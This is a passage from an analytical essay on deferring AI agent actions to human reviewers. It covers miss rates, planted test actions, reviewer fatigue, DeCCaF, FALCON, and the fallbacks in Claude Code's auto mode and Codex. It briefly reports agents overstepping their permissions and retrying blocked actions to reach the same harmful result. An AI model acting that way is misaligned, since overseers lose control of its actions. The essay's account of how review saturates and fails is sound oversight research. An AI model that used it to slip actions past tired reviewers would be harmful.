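Separate rates for deletions, uploads, payments and other types of action would fix this, but each type then needs its own planted actions. Suppose an assessor plants ten bad uploads and the reviewers miss three. That result has a probability of 20% if the true miss rate is 20%, and 21% if the true rate is 40%, so it is little help in telling the two rates apart.

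The next table shows how often the assessor would be wrong if they concluded that the rate is 40% when reviewers miss at least three in ten, and 20% otherwise.

| Planted bad actions of one type | Chance of mistaking 20% for 40% | Chance of mistaking 40% for 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32% | 17% |
| 20 | 20% | 13% |
| 50 | 6% | 5% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |

About 50 planted actions per type are enough if an error of around one in 20 is acceptable. Showing that two types differ, when the assessor knows neither rate in advance, takes about 80 of each. (This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.)

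Fifty planted actions for each of five types makes 250 in total. On the slow schedule considered earlier (100 prompts a day, one planted action per 1,000), a single user would need almost seven years to judge them all, so most operators have to pool results across reviewers. Pooling works best if each person judges only one planted action of each type, because repeated answers from one person add less information than answers from different people.

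Pooling across types also helps. Suppose earlier tests found that miss rates for different types average 30%, with a standard deviation of ten percentage points. In the beta-binomial, the usual statistical model for such rates, this is equivalent to having already seen reviewers miss six of 20 planted actions. The assessor adds these 20 hypothetical actions to the results for a new type. If reviewers miss six of ten real planted actions, the estimate becomes 12 out of 30, or 40%, instead of 60%.

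Pooling gives the ten answers limited weight because they are weak evidence. An estimate from those answers alone would typically be off by about 14 points, compared with 10 for the 30% average alone and 8 for the two combined. Without pooling, the assessor would need 30 planted actions of the new type to match the combined estimate.

Pooling can mislead when reviewers miss one type of bad action much more or less often than the others. If reviewers miss 80% of bad database changes, the pooled estimate from ten planted ones would be 47% on average. The agent would then defer changes with up to a 9.0% chance of harm, when it should block any above 5.5%. A surprising result on a few planted actions is a good reason to plant more of that type before relying on the pooled estimate.

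A table can also have separate cells for early and late reviews, or for different displays, but the number of cells grows quickly. Five types, three stages of a session and two displays make 30 cells. At 50 planted actions per cell, that would require 1,500 answers, compared with the 1,053 in Anthropic's experiment.

### Predicting the error on each case

Instead of using cells, a learned predictor estimates the chance that the reviewer will err from a description of the action. The description might include the command, the files it touches, the agent's confidence, what the prompt shows and the position in the session. Mozannar and Sontag's loss trains such a predictor together with the model that produces the system's own answers. *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) trains it separately, on records of whether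 the person was right.

For each record, the training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the predictor gave to the actual outcome. If it gave the reviewer a 90% chance of being right, the loss is 0.11 when they were right and 2.30 when they were wrong. The loss therefore penalizes confident mistakes heavily, and with enough records the estimates approach the true probabilities.

This model can account for why errors and deferrals tend to fall on the same actions, because it gives hard cases a higher chance of error. But it can do this only if the description includes whatever makes a case hard. If the description of a push is the same whether or not the push contains confidential prices, the predictor will give the same estimate in both cases.

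Predicting whether the reviewer will be right can also hide the miss rate. Suppose an action has a 2% chance of being bad and the reviewer refuses 1% of good actions. They will be right 98.6% of the time if they miss 20% of bad actions, and still 97.4% of the time if they miss 80%. Alves and colleagues weight each record's loss by how serious a mistake on that record would be, so bad cases count for more. With weights of 100 for bad actions and 5 for good ones, the two figures become 93% and 76%. An operator calculating deferral limits could instead fit two predictors, one for misses on known bad actions and one for false alarms on known good ones, since the limits depend on both rates.

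The false-alarm predictor can use thousands of ordinary prompts, but the miss predictor depends on planted actions. Charusaie and colleagues derive a bound on the number of labelled human answers needed to get within ε of the best rule, which grows as log(1/ε)/ε². Under this bound, halving ε takes somewhat more than four times as many answers. They also propose active learning, in which the person judges cases selected to find the boundary between what they judge well and badly. For an agent, that could mean planting more uploads if reviewers catch nearly all bad deletions but only some bad uploads.

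Few reviewers see a given kind of harm often enough to provide useful records of it. A table would show an empty cell for a kind of action with no records, but a predictor will still produce a figure for an action of a kind missing from its data, and there may be no sign that the figure is a guess.

### A reviewer with few recorded answers

A system may have to defer to someone new, because staff change and a coding agent gets new users every day. *Learning to Defer to a Population* (Tailor, Patra and colleagues, 2024) introduces L2D-Pop, a method for deferring to a person whose answers the system has not seen before. It assumes that new people come from the same population as those in the training data, as radiologists with similar medical training might.

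A new reviewer first judges a set of cases with known answers, called the context set. One neural network converts each case and the reviewer's answer into a list of numbers, then averages the lists into a summary of the reviewer. A second network uses this summary and the current case to decide whether to defer. In a refined version, examples that resemble the current case count for more, so a reviewer who is poor overall but good at judging deletions will still receive them. Alternatively, an operator can train a model of the average reviewer, then train it a little further on the new reviewer's answers.

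A small simulation shows why modelling the average expert isn't enough. Tailor and colleagues created three experts who were right 1%, 80% and 95% of the time, and included a group of hard cases on which the system could only guess between two answers. A system fitted to the experts' average accuracy, 59%, deferred the same cases whichever expert was available, which was too many for the worst expert and too few for the best. L2D-Pop deferred no cases to the worst expert and the whole group of hard cases to the best.

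In tests on real images, the context sets had 50 examples for everyday photos and traffic signs, and 140 for skin lesions. The experts were still simulated, each always right on certain classes and right on the others with a probability that the researchers varied from 10% to 95%. The system trained on ten experts, and the researchers replaced five of them for the test. L2D-Pop clearly beat the average model when the experts had different specialities, but its advantage shrank as the experts became more alike. An operator would need to know how much real reviewers differ before investing in such a model.

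Fifty examples also give a less precise estimate of the miss rate than of overall accuracy. Even if half of them are bad and the reviewer misses five of those 25, the 95% interval for the miss rate runs from 9% to 39%, and the prevalence effect could raise the rate in a real queue.

When a person had no context set, L2D-Pop had the system decide nearly 99% of cases. Tailor and colleagues call this safe, but it would not be safe for an agent that allows every action it doesn't defer. With the costs used here, an agent that can't rely on its reviewer should block any action with more than a 4.8% chance of harm.

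EA-L2D, a simpler method, uses Bayesian statistics to estimate a person's accuracy on each class from the context set, much as the earlier example did with imaginary actions. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, it did badly on images from 100 classes, which they attribute to its reliance on counts. Fifty answers spread over 100 classes would average half an answer per class, so the estimate would depend mostly on prior assumptions.

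Both approaches may fail if the new reviewer is unlike anyone in the training data. *Identity-Free Deferral For Unseen Experts* finds that existing methods can perform poorly for such reviewers because they tie what they learn to particular classes. For example, if everyone in the training data who was good at judging uploads was bad at judging deletions, a network could learn that pattern and make wrong predictions about someone who is good at both. The paper proposes a design whose decisions stay the same if someone renumbers the classes.

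Another approach is to fill in the missing answers with synthetic ones. *Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (2025) describes a method that generates these for many experts from a few real answers, and reports that a system trained on them approached "oracle-level performance". Synthetic answers can make training easier, but they contain no new observations of the reviewer. If the few real answers include no bad uploads, the synthetic ones can only reproduce an assumption about how the reviewer would judge bad uploads.

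### Several reviewers with limited time

An operator with a team of reviewers also has to choose who reviews each action. The best reviewer won't have time for all of them, and giving each action to the best reviewer available when it arrives can waste that reviewer's time on easy work.

Suppose one bad payment and one bad deletion arrive together, and each of two reviewers can take one.

| | Misses bad payments | Misses bad deletions |
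|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A | 10% | 20% |
| Reviewer B | 15% | 60% |

Reviewer A is better than reviewer B at judging both the payment and the deletion. If the system assigns the payment first and gives it to A, B gets the deletion, and the expected number of misses is 0.70. Giving the deletion to A and the payment to B halves this to 0.35.

DeCCaF, a system by Alves and colleagues, makes such choices for a whole batch of cases. It has three parts: a classifier that can decide cases itself, a model of the team's errors, and a program that searches for the assignment with the best expected result within each person's limit. The limits are not part of the training, so an operator can change them without retraining, for example when someone goes on holiday.

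The error model covers the whole team but takes the reviewer's identity as an input, so it can learn shared patterns from everyone's records and still allow for individual differences. Each training case needs an answer from only one person, which suits ordinary work, where two people rarely judge the same case. Many earlier methods for several experts assumed that every expert had answered every case.

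Some other methods penalize deferring to a person. *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2023) allows a separate penalty for each expert, which can combine a penalty for errors with a fixed amount for each deferral. Raising the fixed amount reduces deferrals to that expert, but it can't guarantee that they receive no more than 50 cases on a day when two colleagues are ill.

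Alves and colleagues also argue against training the classifier and the deferral rule jointly. A jointly trained classifier may not learn to handle the cases it is likely to defer, and will then do badly on them if nobody is available. This would be a serious weakness in an agent that works while its user sleeps.

DeCCaF was tested on a million synthetic applications for bank accounts, 1.1% of them fraudulent. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, which DeCCaF divided between the classifier and nine simulated fraud analysts. DeCCaF reduced the cost of mistakes by an average of 8.4% across the scenarios.

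The analysts' errors depended on the features of each application, which is more realistic than a fixed error rate. But the analysts behaved very differently from people approving commands. In one scenario, 11.3% of the alerts were fraudulent, and the analysts missed 17% of the frauds and rejected 28% of the legitimate applications (calculated from the published outcomes). Users of coding agents refuse about 3% of all prompts.

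The training data were also plentiful. Each analyst had judged about 2,900 alerts, which at that rate would include about 330 frauds. A coding agent's user who sees 100 prompts a day, with one bad action per 1,000, would take about nine years to see that many bad actions.

Montreuil, Ooi and colleagues find in *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* that existing training losses work less well as more experts are added, and tend to suppress rare specialists. A reviewer who handles few actions but is the only one able to judge database changes could therefore receive too few of them, even if the theory guarantees that the system would learn the best rule from unlimited data.

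DeCCaF keeps each person's workload within a limit, but assumes that workload doesn't affect their accuracy up to that limit. If the limit is 200 actions, its predicted accuracy is the same on the 200th as on the first.

### A reviewer whose accuracy changes with load

FALCON, the system in Zhang and colleagues' 2026 paper, drops that assumption. Its simulated person warms up over the first few reviews, reaches a peak, and then declines. If n is the number of cases the person has judged, accuracy before the peak is

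start + (peak − start)·(n/n_peak)²

and after it

floor + (peak − floor) / (1 + e^(k(n − n_mid)))

Here n_peak is where the peak occurs, n_mid is the midpoint of the decline and k is its steepness. The second formula is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that falls slowly, then faster, then slowly again.

One of the paper's example curves has a start of 0.8, a peak of 0.95, a floor of 0.5 and a steepness of 0.09. In a session of 100 cases, the peak comes after 2.5 reviews and the midpoint after 50.

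| Reviews completed | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 2 | 90% |
| 20 | 92% |
| 50 | 73% |
| 80 | 53% |

Only cases that go to the person count towards n, so each deferral past the peak makes the next one slightly less reliable.

Suppose the AI is right 65% of the time, and every case is equally hard for it. The accuracy of a person on this curve would fall below 65% after about 58 reviews. If the system deferred all 100 cases, about 72 of the answers would be right, compared with about 77 if it deferred 58 and let the AI decide the rest. A system that modeled the person only by their average accuracy of 72% would defer everything.

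Zhang and colleagues express this as a constrained Markov decision process. A Markov decision process describes a series of choices, each of which affects the situation for the next. In FALCON, the situation is the current image and the number of images the person has judged. The system chooses whether the AI or the person answers, and it earns a point for each correct answer. The process is "constrained" because the system must also keep the share of deferred images within set limits.

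FALCON learns its policy by trial and error over many simulated sessions. If it defers too many or too few images, a penalty grows until the share it defers returns to the permitted range. For example, to have the AI decide about 40% of the images, Zhang and colleagues limited the share deferred to the person to 55–65%.

The scores below compare FALCON with four methods that assume the reviewer's accuracy is fixed, including L2D-Pop and EA-L2D, on four sets of images. Each score is accuracy in percent, averaged over every division of the work from all human to all AI.

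| Images | Classes | FALCON | Best fixed-accuracy method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday photos (Cifar100) | 100 | 74.0 | 71.0 (L2D-Pop) |
| Colon tissue (Chaoyang) | 4 | 84.1 | 83.2 (Mozannar and Sontag) |
| Photos labelled by emotion (Flickr10K) | 8 | 64.4 | 63.3 (EA-L2D) |
| Collagen under a microscope (MiceBone) | 3 | 86.1 | 84.6 (Mozannar and Sontag) |

FALCON came first on all four, by 0.9 to 3.0 points. On the everyday photos, Zhang and colleagues also varied how quickly the person tired. When the methods had trained on the fatigue curve used in the test, FALCON led the best alternative by 0.8 points for a person whose accuracy stayed above 80%, 3.8 for normal fatigue and 5.0 for a person who fell from above 90% to below 50% within 80 steps. It also led by 2.5 to 4.6 points on these three curves without training on them. With the steady person, dividing the work between person and AI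 didn't improve results.

Part of FALCON's advantage could have come from its network's memory of earlier steps. Zhang and colleagues tested this by adding the same kind of memory to a fixed-accuracy method. The change improved results when few images went to the person but worsened them when many did, so planning ahead also seems to matter.

All of this depends on simulated fatigue. The simulated person's error doesn't depend on how hard the image is. At a given point in the session, they are as likely to be right about a blurred photo as a clear one, so their errors covary with the system's deferrals only through workload. FALCON can therefore send them the AI's hardest images without the difficulty lowering their accuracy. Real reviewers often find the same images hard as the AI does, so the gains from deferring to them would probably be smaller.

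Zhang and colleagues describe one test as using real human behaviour. They took a published curve from 1997, in which radiologists' correct recall rate fell from 78% to 66% over 100 mammograms, and applied it to a simulated person classifying colon tissue. FALCON outperformed the other methods in this test too, but no radiologist judged any of the images. The curve also shows a much larger decline than the breast-screening trial did.

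The simulated decline on everyday photos is larger still. Peak accuracy is always at least 80% and the floor at most 50%, so a person who judges enough images loses at least 30 points. If real reviewers decline less, FALCON's advantage should be nearer to the 0.8 points it had with the steady person. Its policy depends on the number of reviews, not on whether the person's recent answers were right, so it can't detect someone who tires unusually fast. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that people differ in how they tire and that difficult cases are more tiring, which their model leaves out.

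FALCON would need another change before it could handle approvals. It models a single accuracy figure, and by that measure the hypothetical reviewer described earlier, who approved all 500 actions without reading them, would score the same as FALCON's example person does after 20 reviews. An agent would need separate curves for misses and false alarms, and Anthropic's two catch rates are not enough data to fit even one of them.

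### Predicting what a person would approve

An operator could train a model of the reviewer on the user's past approvals and refusals, which every agent already collects. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a predictor that learns from users' past choices which data access permissions they would grant. Such a predictor doesn't require planting actions or establishing the right answers.

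It also addresses a different question, because a higher miss rate makes a reviewer more likely to approve an action but less likely to judge it correctly.

The reviewer discussed earlier refuses 1% of good actions. Suppose each action has a 2% chance of being bad. If the reviewer's miss rate is 20%, they approve 97.4% of these actions and are right about 98.6%. If it is 80%, they approve 98.6% and are right about 97.4%. The worse reviewer is more predictable, so a system that treated predicted approval as a sign of safety would trust them more.

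The difference matters less when the user's wishes define the right answer. For example, whether an assistant may give a delivery company the user's home address is largely up to the user, and their past choices are reasonable evidence of what they want. The difference matters most when the user doesn't know what they are approving. Someone who has approved 50 routine pushes will probably approve the 51st even if it leaks confidential prices, and a predictor trained on those approvals would correctly predict that.

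Even a user's wishes can be hard to infer from their approvals. The rule-writers in Yan's study often approved kinds of action they had earlier answered "never" to, so a predictor trained on their answers to prompts would learn a more permissive policy than one trained on their stated preferences. The first predictor would also learn that the unrequested airport call was fine, because nearly everyone approved it.

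An agent that skips prompts whenever it predicts approval repeats the reviewer's mistaken approvals and removes the reviewer's chance to catch them. A safer design would skip a prompt only if the chance of harm, estimated separately from labelled actions, is also below the lower limit for deferral. An assessor can check how much the predictor has learned from mistaken approvals by running it on planted bad actions. If it predicts approval for most of them, it may model the reviewer accurately, but it can't be used to judge which actions are safe.

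## Setting the deferral rule and checking it in use

The deferral rule determines how much the reviewer has to check, which affects how often the reviewer catches harmful actions. The best choice of rule depends in turn on that catch rate. An operator who measures the catch rate under one rule and uses it to set another may therefore find that the rate changes under the new rule.

Suppose a reviewer catches 17% of harmful actions in the first 50 reviews of a session and 5% afterwards, as in Anthropic's experiment. If the agent defers 100 actions per session, the average catch rate is 11%. With the costs used earlier (100 for a harmful action, 5 for blocking a good one, 0.2 for a review) and a false-alarm rate of 3%, deferral is the best choice under the two-threshold rule for actions with a 3.1% to 5.0% chance of harm. Applying these limits may reduce deferrals to fewer than 50 per session.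 The catch rate would then rise to 17%, which would widen the range to between 2.0% and 5.3% and add some deferrals back. The operator has to change the rule, measure again and recalculate until the limits stop changing.

Even then the limits may be too generous, because the calculation treats each action separately. In a session that runs past 50 reviews, every extra early deferral pushes another action out of the first 50. If that action has a 2% chance of being harmful, the expected loss is 0.12 × 0.02 × 100, or 0.24, which is more than the cost of the review. Adding this loss to the review cost raises the lower limit from 2.0% to 3.4%. FALCON's planning over a whole session accounts for the same effect.

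A longer queue also makes other cases wait. Lykouris and Weng (2024), in *Learning to Defer in Content Moderation*, study this problem on social media, where Facebook reported about 15,000 reviewers for 60 billion posts a month. Platforms typically send a post to a person if its predicted harm falls between two fixed thresholds, however many posts are already waiting. Lykouris and Weng instead weigh the expected loss from deciding without a person against the delay that one more review would cause. They estimate that delay from the number of similar posts in the queue. The busier reviewers are, the higher the expected loss must be for a post to be deferred. A rule like this would suit events like the power cut that multiplied Waymo's requests.

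In their model, reviewers are always right, so a long queue causes delays but no mistakes. An operator could account for mistakes by raising the penalty for deferring as the reviewer's load grows, but that would require measuring how real reviewers' accuracy changes with load.

### A simulation in which more review does harm

In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, Emre Turan simulates the whole loop on 125 agent actions. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as actions to block, and counts the last two groups, 83 actions, as dangerous. Each action gets a risk score from fixed rules or a language model, and the agent defers every action that scores above a cut-off.

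The simulated reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set capacity. After that, the chance of a catch falls by two percentage points with each review until it reaches 20%. With a capacity of 25 reviews, it reaches 20% at the 65th review.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best share to defer | Dangerous actions that get through at that share | Dangerous actions that get through if the agent defers everything |
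|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

At a capacity of 25, deferring everything lets through about 47 of the 83 dangerous actions, compared with 35 at the best share.

This shape follows from the assumption about the reviewer, as Turan acknowledges. If the reviewer's accuracy stayed constant, deferring more actions could never let more dangerous ones through. The simulation shows what would happen if people tired this way, but it isn't evidence that they do.

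The result also depends on the order of the reviews. In this model, extra deferrals do harm only when they come before a dangerous action and use up the reviewer's capacity. If the reviewer always saw the riskiest actions first, adding safer ones at the end of the queue would not reduce the number of dangerous actions caught. An operator could sort a backlog from many agents this way, but a single agent has to defer its actions in the order it reaches them.

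The percentages are not forecasts, because two-thirds of the actions are dangerous, far more than in any normal queue, and the reviewer starts out perfect, unlike Anthropic's testers. "Dangerous" also covers actions that only needed approval, such as running `git reset --hard` when there is unpushed work.

The labels are one person's judgement. The paper reports a kappa of 0.52 for agreement between reviewers, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers were a language model playing three characters, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance, so the kappa does not directly measure how far human reviewers would agree. The pragmatic character called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one called 45 safe.

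### One hundred actions with measured catch rates

The rates from Anthropic's experiment allow a similar comparison with an imperfect reviewer. Suppose an agent proposes 100 actions in a session, two of them harmful and equally likely to come at any point. If the agent defers all 100, each half contains one harmful action on average, and the reviewer catches an average of 0.17 + 0.05 = 0.22 harmful actions. If the agent defers only the 20 it considers riskiest, and these include 1.6 of the harmful actions on average, the reviewer catches an average of 1.6 × 0.17 = 0.27.

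A fair comparison also has to count the harmful actions that nobody reviews.

| | Caught | Missed in review | Never reviewed | Total that go ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defer all 100 | 0.22 | 1.78 | 0 | 1.78 |
| Defer the 20 riskiest | 0.27 | 1.33 | 0.40 | 1.73 |

The shorter queue prevents about one more harmful action in every 20 sessions and requires a fifth as many reviews. It prevents more harm as long as it contains, on average, at least 1.3 of the two harmful actions, since 1.3 × 0.17 is 0.22. An agent that ranks risk poorly could easily include fewer.

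The comparison assumes that all harmful actions are equally hard for the reviewer to catch. If the harmful actions left out of the short queue are the obvious ones, deferring everything could be better. For that to happen with the other figures unchanged, the reviewer would have to be about 2.2 times as likely to catch the omitted actions as the ones in the short queue.

It also assumes that individual reviewers become less accurate as they review more actions. If the fall from 17% to 5% arose only because careless testers had longer sessions, shortening the queue would not make anyone more accurate. A reviewer who always caught 13.6%, the overall rate in the experiment, would catch 0.27 harmful actions by reviewing everything and 0.22 by reviewing 20 actions. The better rule therefore depends on whether individual reviewers decline, which Anthropic's published results do not settle. The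 example also leaves out the possibility that people are more alert when reviewing the short queue, because 8% of its actions are harmful instead of 2%.

Neither queue is the best option once the costs are included. With a false-alarm rate of 3%, the expected cost per session is 213 for deferring all 100 actions, 180 for deferring the riskiest 20, and 200 for allowing everything without review. Blocking the riskiest 20 and allowing the rest would reduce it to 132, because those 20 have an average 8% chance of harm, which is above the upper limit for deferring to such a weak reviewer. For deferring the 20 to match blocking them, the reviewer would have to catch about 47% of the harmful actions. Participants in the studies by Yan and by Hossain and colleagues reached that rate, but in easier conditions.

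### What an operator can learn from live use

Review can stop working without any visible sign, so an operator who waits for an incident may find out late. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for what happens when agents act faster than people can review, and warns that the problem can be present long before a failure gets through. Over time, reviewers may also lose the skills they need to judge the work.

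Ordinary records are a poor substitute for a test because they leave out much of what an assessor needs.

| What happens to the action | Reviewer's answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The agent goes ahead without asking | None | Visible, though sometimes late |
| The reviewer approves | Recorded | Visible, though sometimes late |
| The reviewer refuses | Recorded | None |
| The agent blocks it without asking | None | None |

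A refused action never runs, so usually no outcome can show whether the refusal was right. In the earlier invented example of 500 reviews, the operator would see 76 refusals without knowing that 30 prevented harm and 46 were false alarms. Later damage might reveal the ten misses, but the operator would also need the number of catches to calculate the miss rate. The operator can settle some cases by running the refused command in an isolated copy of the project, which can show whether a script deletes files but not whether the user would have agreed to share a price list.

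A test set built from known incidents has a similar gap because it omits actions that everyone overlooked, which may be the hardest to recognise. Anthropic's 52 real cases of agents overstepping, for example, came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it afterwards.

Planted actions avoid this problem, and an operator can decide in advance how to act on the results. For example, actions with a 10% chance of harm are worth deferring only if the miss rate is below about 42%. If the operator plants 50 bad actions of that kind and reviewers miss 28 or more, the whole 95% interval for the miss rate is above 42%, and the agent should start blocking these actions. If reviewers miss 13 or fewer, the whole interval is below 42%, and deferral can continue. If they miss 14 to 27, the operator needs to plant more actions.

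Planting can only test for kinds of harm that somebody has thought of. Having other people review a random sample of decisions can reveal other kinds, provided they don't know the original answer and have enough time and information to do better than the first reviewer. The sample should include refusals as well as approvals. Suppose the operator rechecks all 76 refusals in the example and finds that 30 were right, then rechecks 100 of the 424 approvals and finds that two were wrong. This implies about eight misses among all the approvals and a miss rate of 22%, but the interval runs from 7% to 50%.

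Reviewing a sample of actions that the agent never deferred tests a different part of the rule, the agent's estimate of risk. In the 100-action example, the 80 actions outside the short queue should have an average chance of harm of 0.5%. If second reviewers find no harm in n such actions, the true rate is probably below 3/n, so they would need to review 600 without finding any harm to support the 0.5% estimate. Lykouris and Weng build this kind of learning into the rule itself. Their system sometimes sends a post to a person mainly because the answer would improve later decisions. It allows only one such post in the queue at a time so that learning doesn't crowd out ordinary reviews.

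Decision times are easy to record and can reveal approvals made too quickly for the user to have read the prompt. But a fast answer to `npm test` may be sensible, and a user may answer slowly only because they stepped away. The breast-screening readers also got faster without finding significantly fewer cancers. A more informative check is whether a person spends longer on risky commands than on routine ones, and whether that difference disappears as the session goes on.

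The refusal rate at each position in the session is just as easy to measure, but it mostly reflects false alarms. If 2% of actions are harmful and the reviewer refuses 3% of harmless ones, a fall in the catch rate from 17% to 5% lowers the total refusal rate only from 3.3% to 3.0%. Most operators would never notice that change, so a flat refusal rate doesn't show that reviewers still catch harmful actions. If the reviewer instead approves more of everything without reading, the refusal rate drops to about 1%. A fall that steep is a reason to plant more actions late in the session, though the agent may also have moved on to safer work.

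### When a classifier reviews first

Blocking the riskiest actions gave the best result in the 100-action example, and Claude Code's auto mode works roughly this way. A classifier reviews actions first. In Anthropic's experiment, it stopped 89% of the planted commands. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking people for approval. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, users can't change these limits, but they can see a list of blocked actions and approve any of them for another try. In sessions with nobody to ask, reaching either limit originally ended the process, but the agent now continues without the blocked action.

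This changes which actions people judge. Suppose one action in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier misses 17% of harmful actions and blocks 0.4% of harmless ones, as in Anthropic's earlier tests. Out of 100,000 actions, it would block 83 harmful ones and about 400 harmless ones. About 17% of blocked actions would be harmful, compared with 0.1% of all actions, so a person reviewing blocked actions would see harmful ones far more often than someone answering ordinary prompts.

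A person has to answer a prompt only after repeated blocks, which rarely happen by chance. If false alarms were independent, the chance of the classifier blocking any given three harmless actions in a row would be about 1 in 16 million, and 20 false alarms would take about 5,000 harmless actions to accumulate. The blocks that lead to most fallbacks must therefore share a cause. The agent may keep trying to reach the same harmful result, which is what Anthropic designed the fallback to stop, or the classifier may keep misjudging the same kind of harmless action. Anthropic now tells users that repeated blocks usually mean the classifier lacks context about their infrastructure. If that is right, most of the actions people see after a fallback are acceptable, and users may learn to expect that.

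People may judge these prompts better than ordinary ones because they see fewer of them and so should be less tired of them. Vorwerck (2026), writing for Anthropic in *Running auto mode in production*, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. Users also know what they meant to authorise, and in most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had misjudged whether the user had consented.

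Other features of the fallback could make people's judgement worse. Vorwerck describes an engineer at Nuro, a self-driving company, who runs three or four sessions at once and left one agent working from ten at night until five in the morning. Someone who returns to a prompt after hours away has to reconstruct what the agent was doing. Approving the action also turns auto mode back on, which gives the user a reason to approve it that is unrelated to its safety. A wrong approval may cause more trouble later, because the classifier sometimes treats approval of one action as consent to a similar one.

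Anthropic has not published miss or false-alarm rates for people answering these prompts. The nearest figure comes from its testers, who caught 15% of the planted commands that the classifier blocked. But those testers saw ordinary prompts and didn't know the classifier had blocked anything. Knowing about the blocks might make people more careful, or they might assume the classifier had blocked another harmless command.

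Only blocks trigger the fallback, so it doesn't catch harmful actions that the classifier allows. Users can catch some of these by requiring a prompt for certain kinds of action, whatever the classifier decides. A platform manager at Garner Health, one of the customers Vorwerck interviewed, set auto mode not to approve messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto, a software company, switches out of auto mode when working on production systems and checks each step by hand. Both rules keep the queue short, and users are well placed to judge messages to other people. However, Anthropic chose which customers to feature, and none of their accounts includes an error rate.

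OpenAI has a similar arrangement for its coding agent, Codex. When Codex asks to act outside its sandbox, the restricted area where it normally works, a separate agent reviews the request in place of the user (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). OpenAI reports that sessions stop for human approval about 200 times less often than in manual mode, and that the reviewing agent approves around 99% of requests. Like the 97% for Claude Code's users, that approval rate doesn't measure how many harmful requests get through. After a denial, OpenAI instructs Codex to find a materially safer way or stop and ask the user. Codex therefore helps decide whether the user hears about the denied action, and the user's accuracy may depend on how Codex describes the problem.

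A single team would need a long time to measure accuracy after a fallback. At Gusto, about 10% of one team's session transcripts included a block, so sessions with three blocks in a row or 20 in total must be rarer. If 1% of sessions reached a fallback, collecting 50 answers would take 5,000 sessions. With so few fallbacks, a team could instead have a second person recheck every one.

A company with many users could run a proper experiment by replacing the text of some fallback prompts with a dangerous command and others with a similar harmless one, without running either. It could also mention the earlier blocks to only half of the users, to test whether seeing this makes people more careful or just quicker to overrule the classifier.
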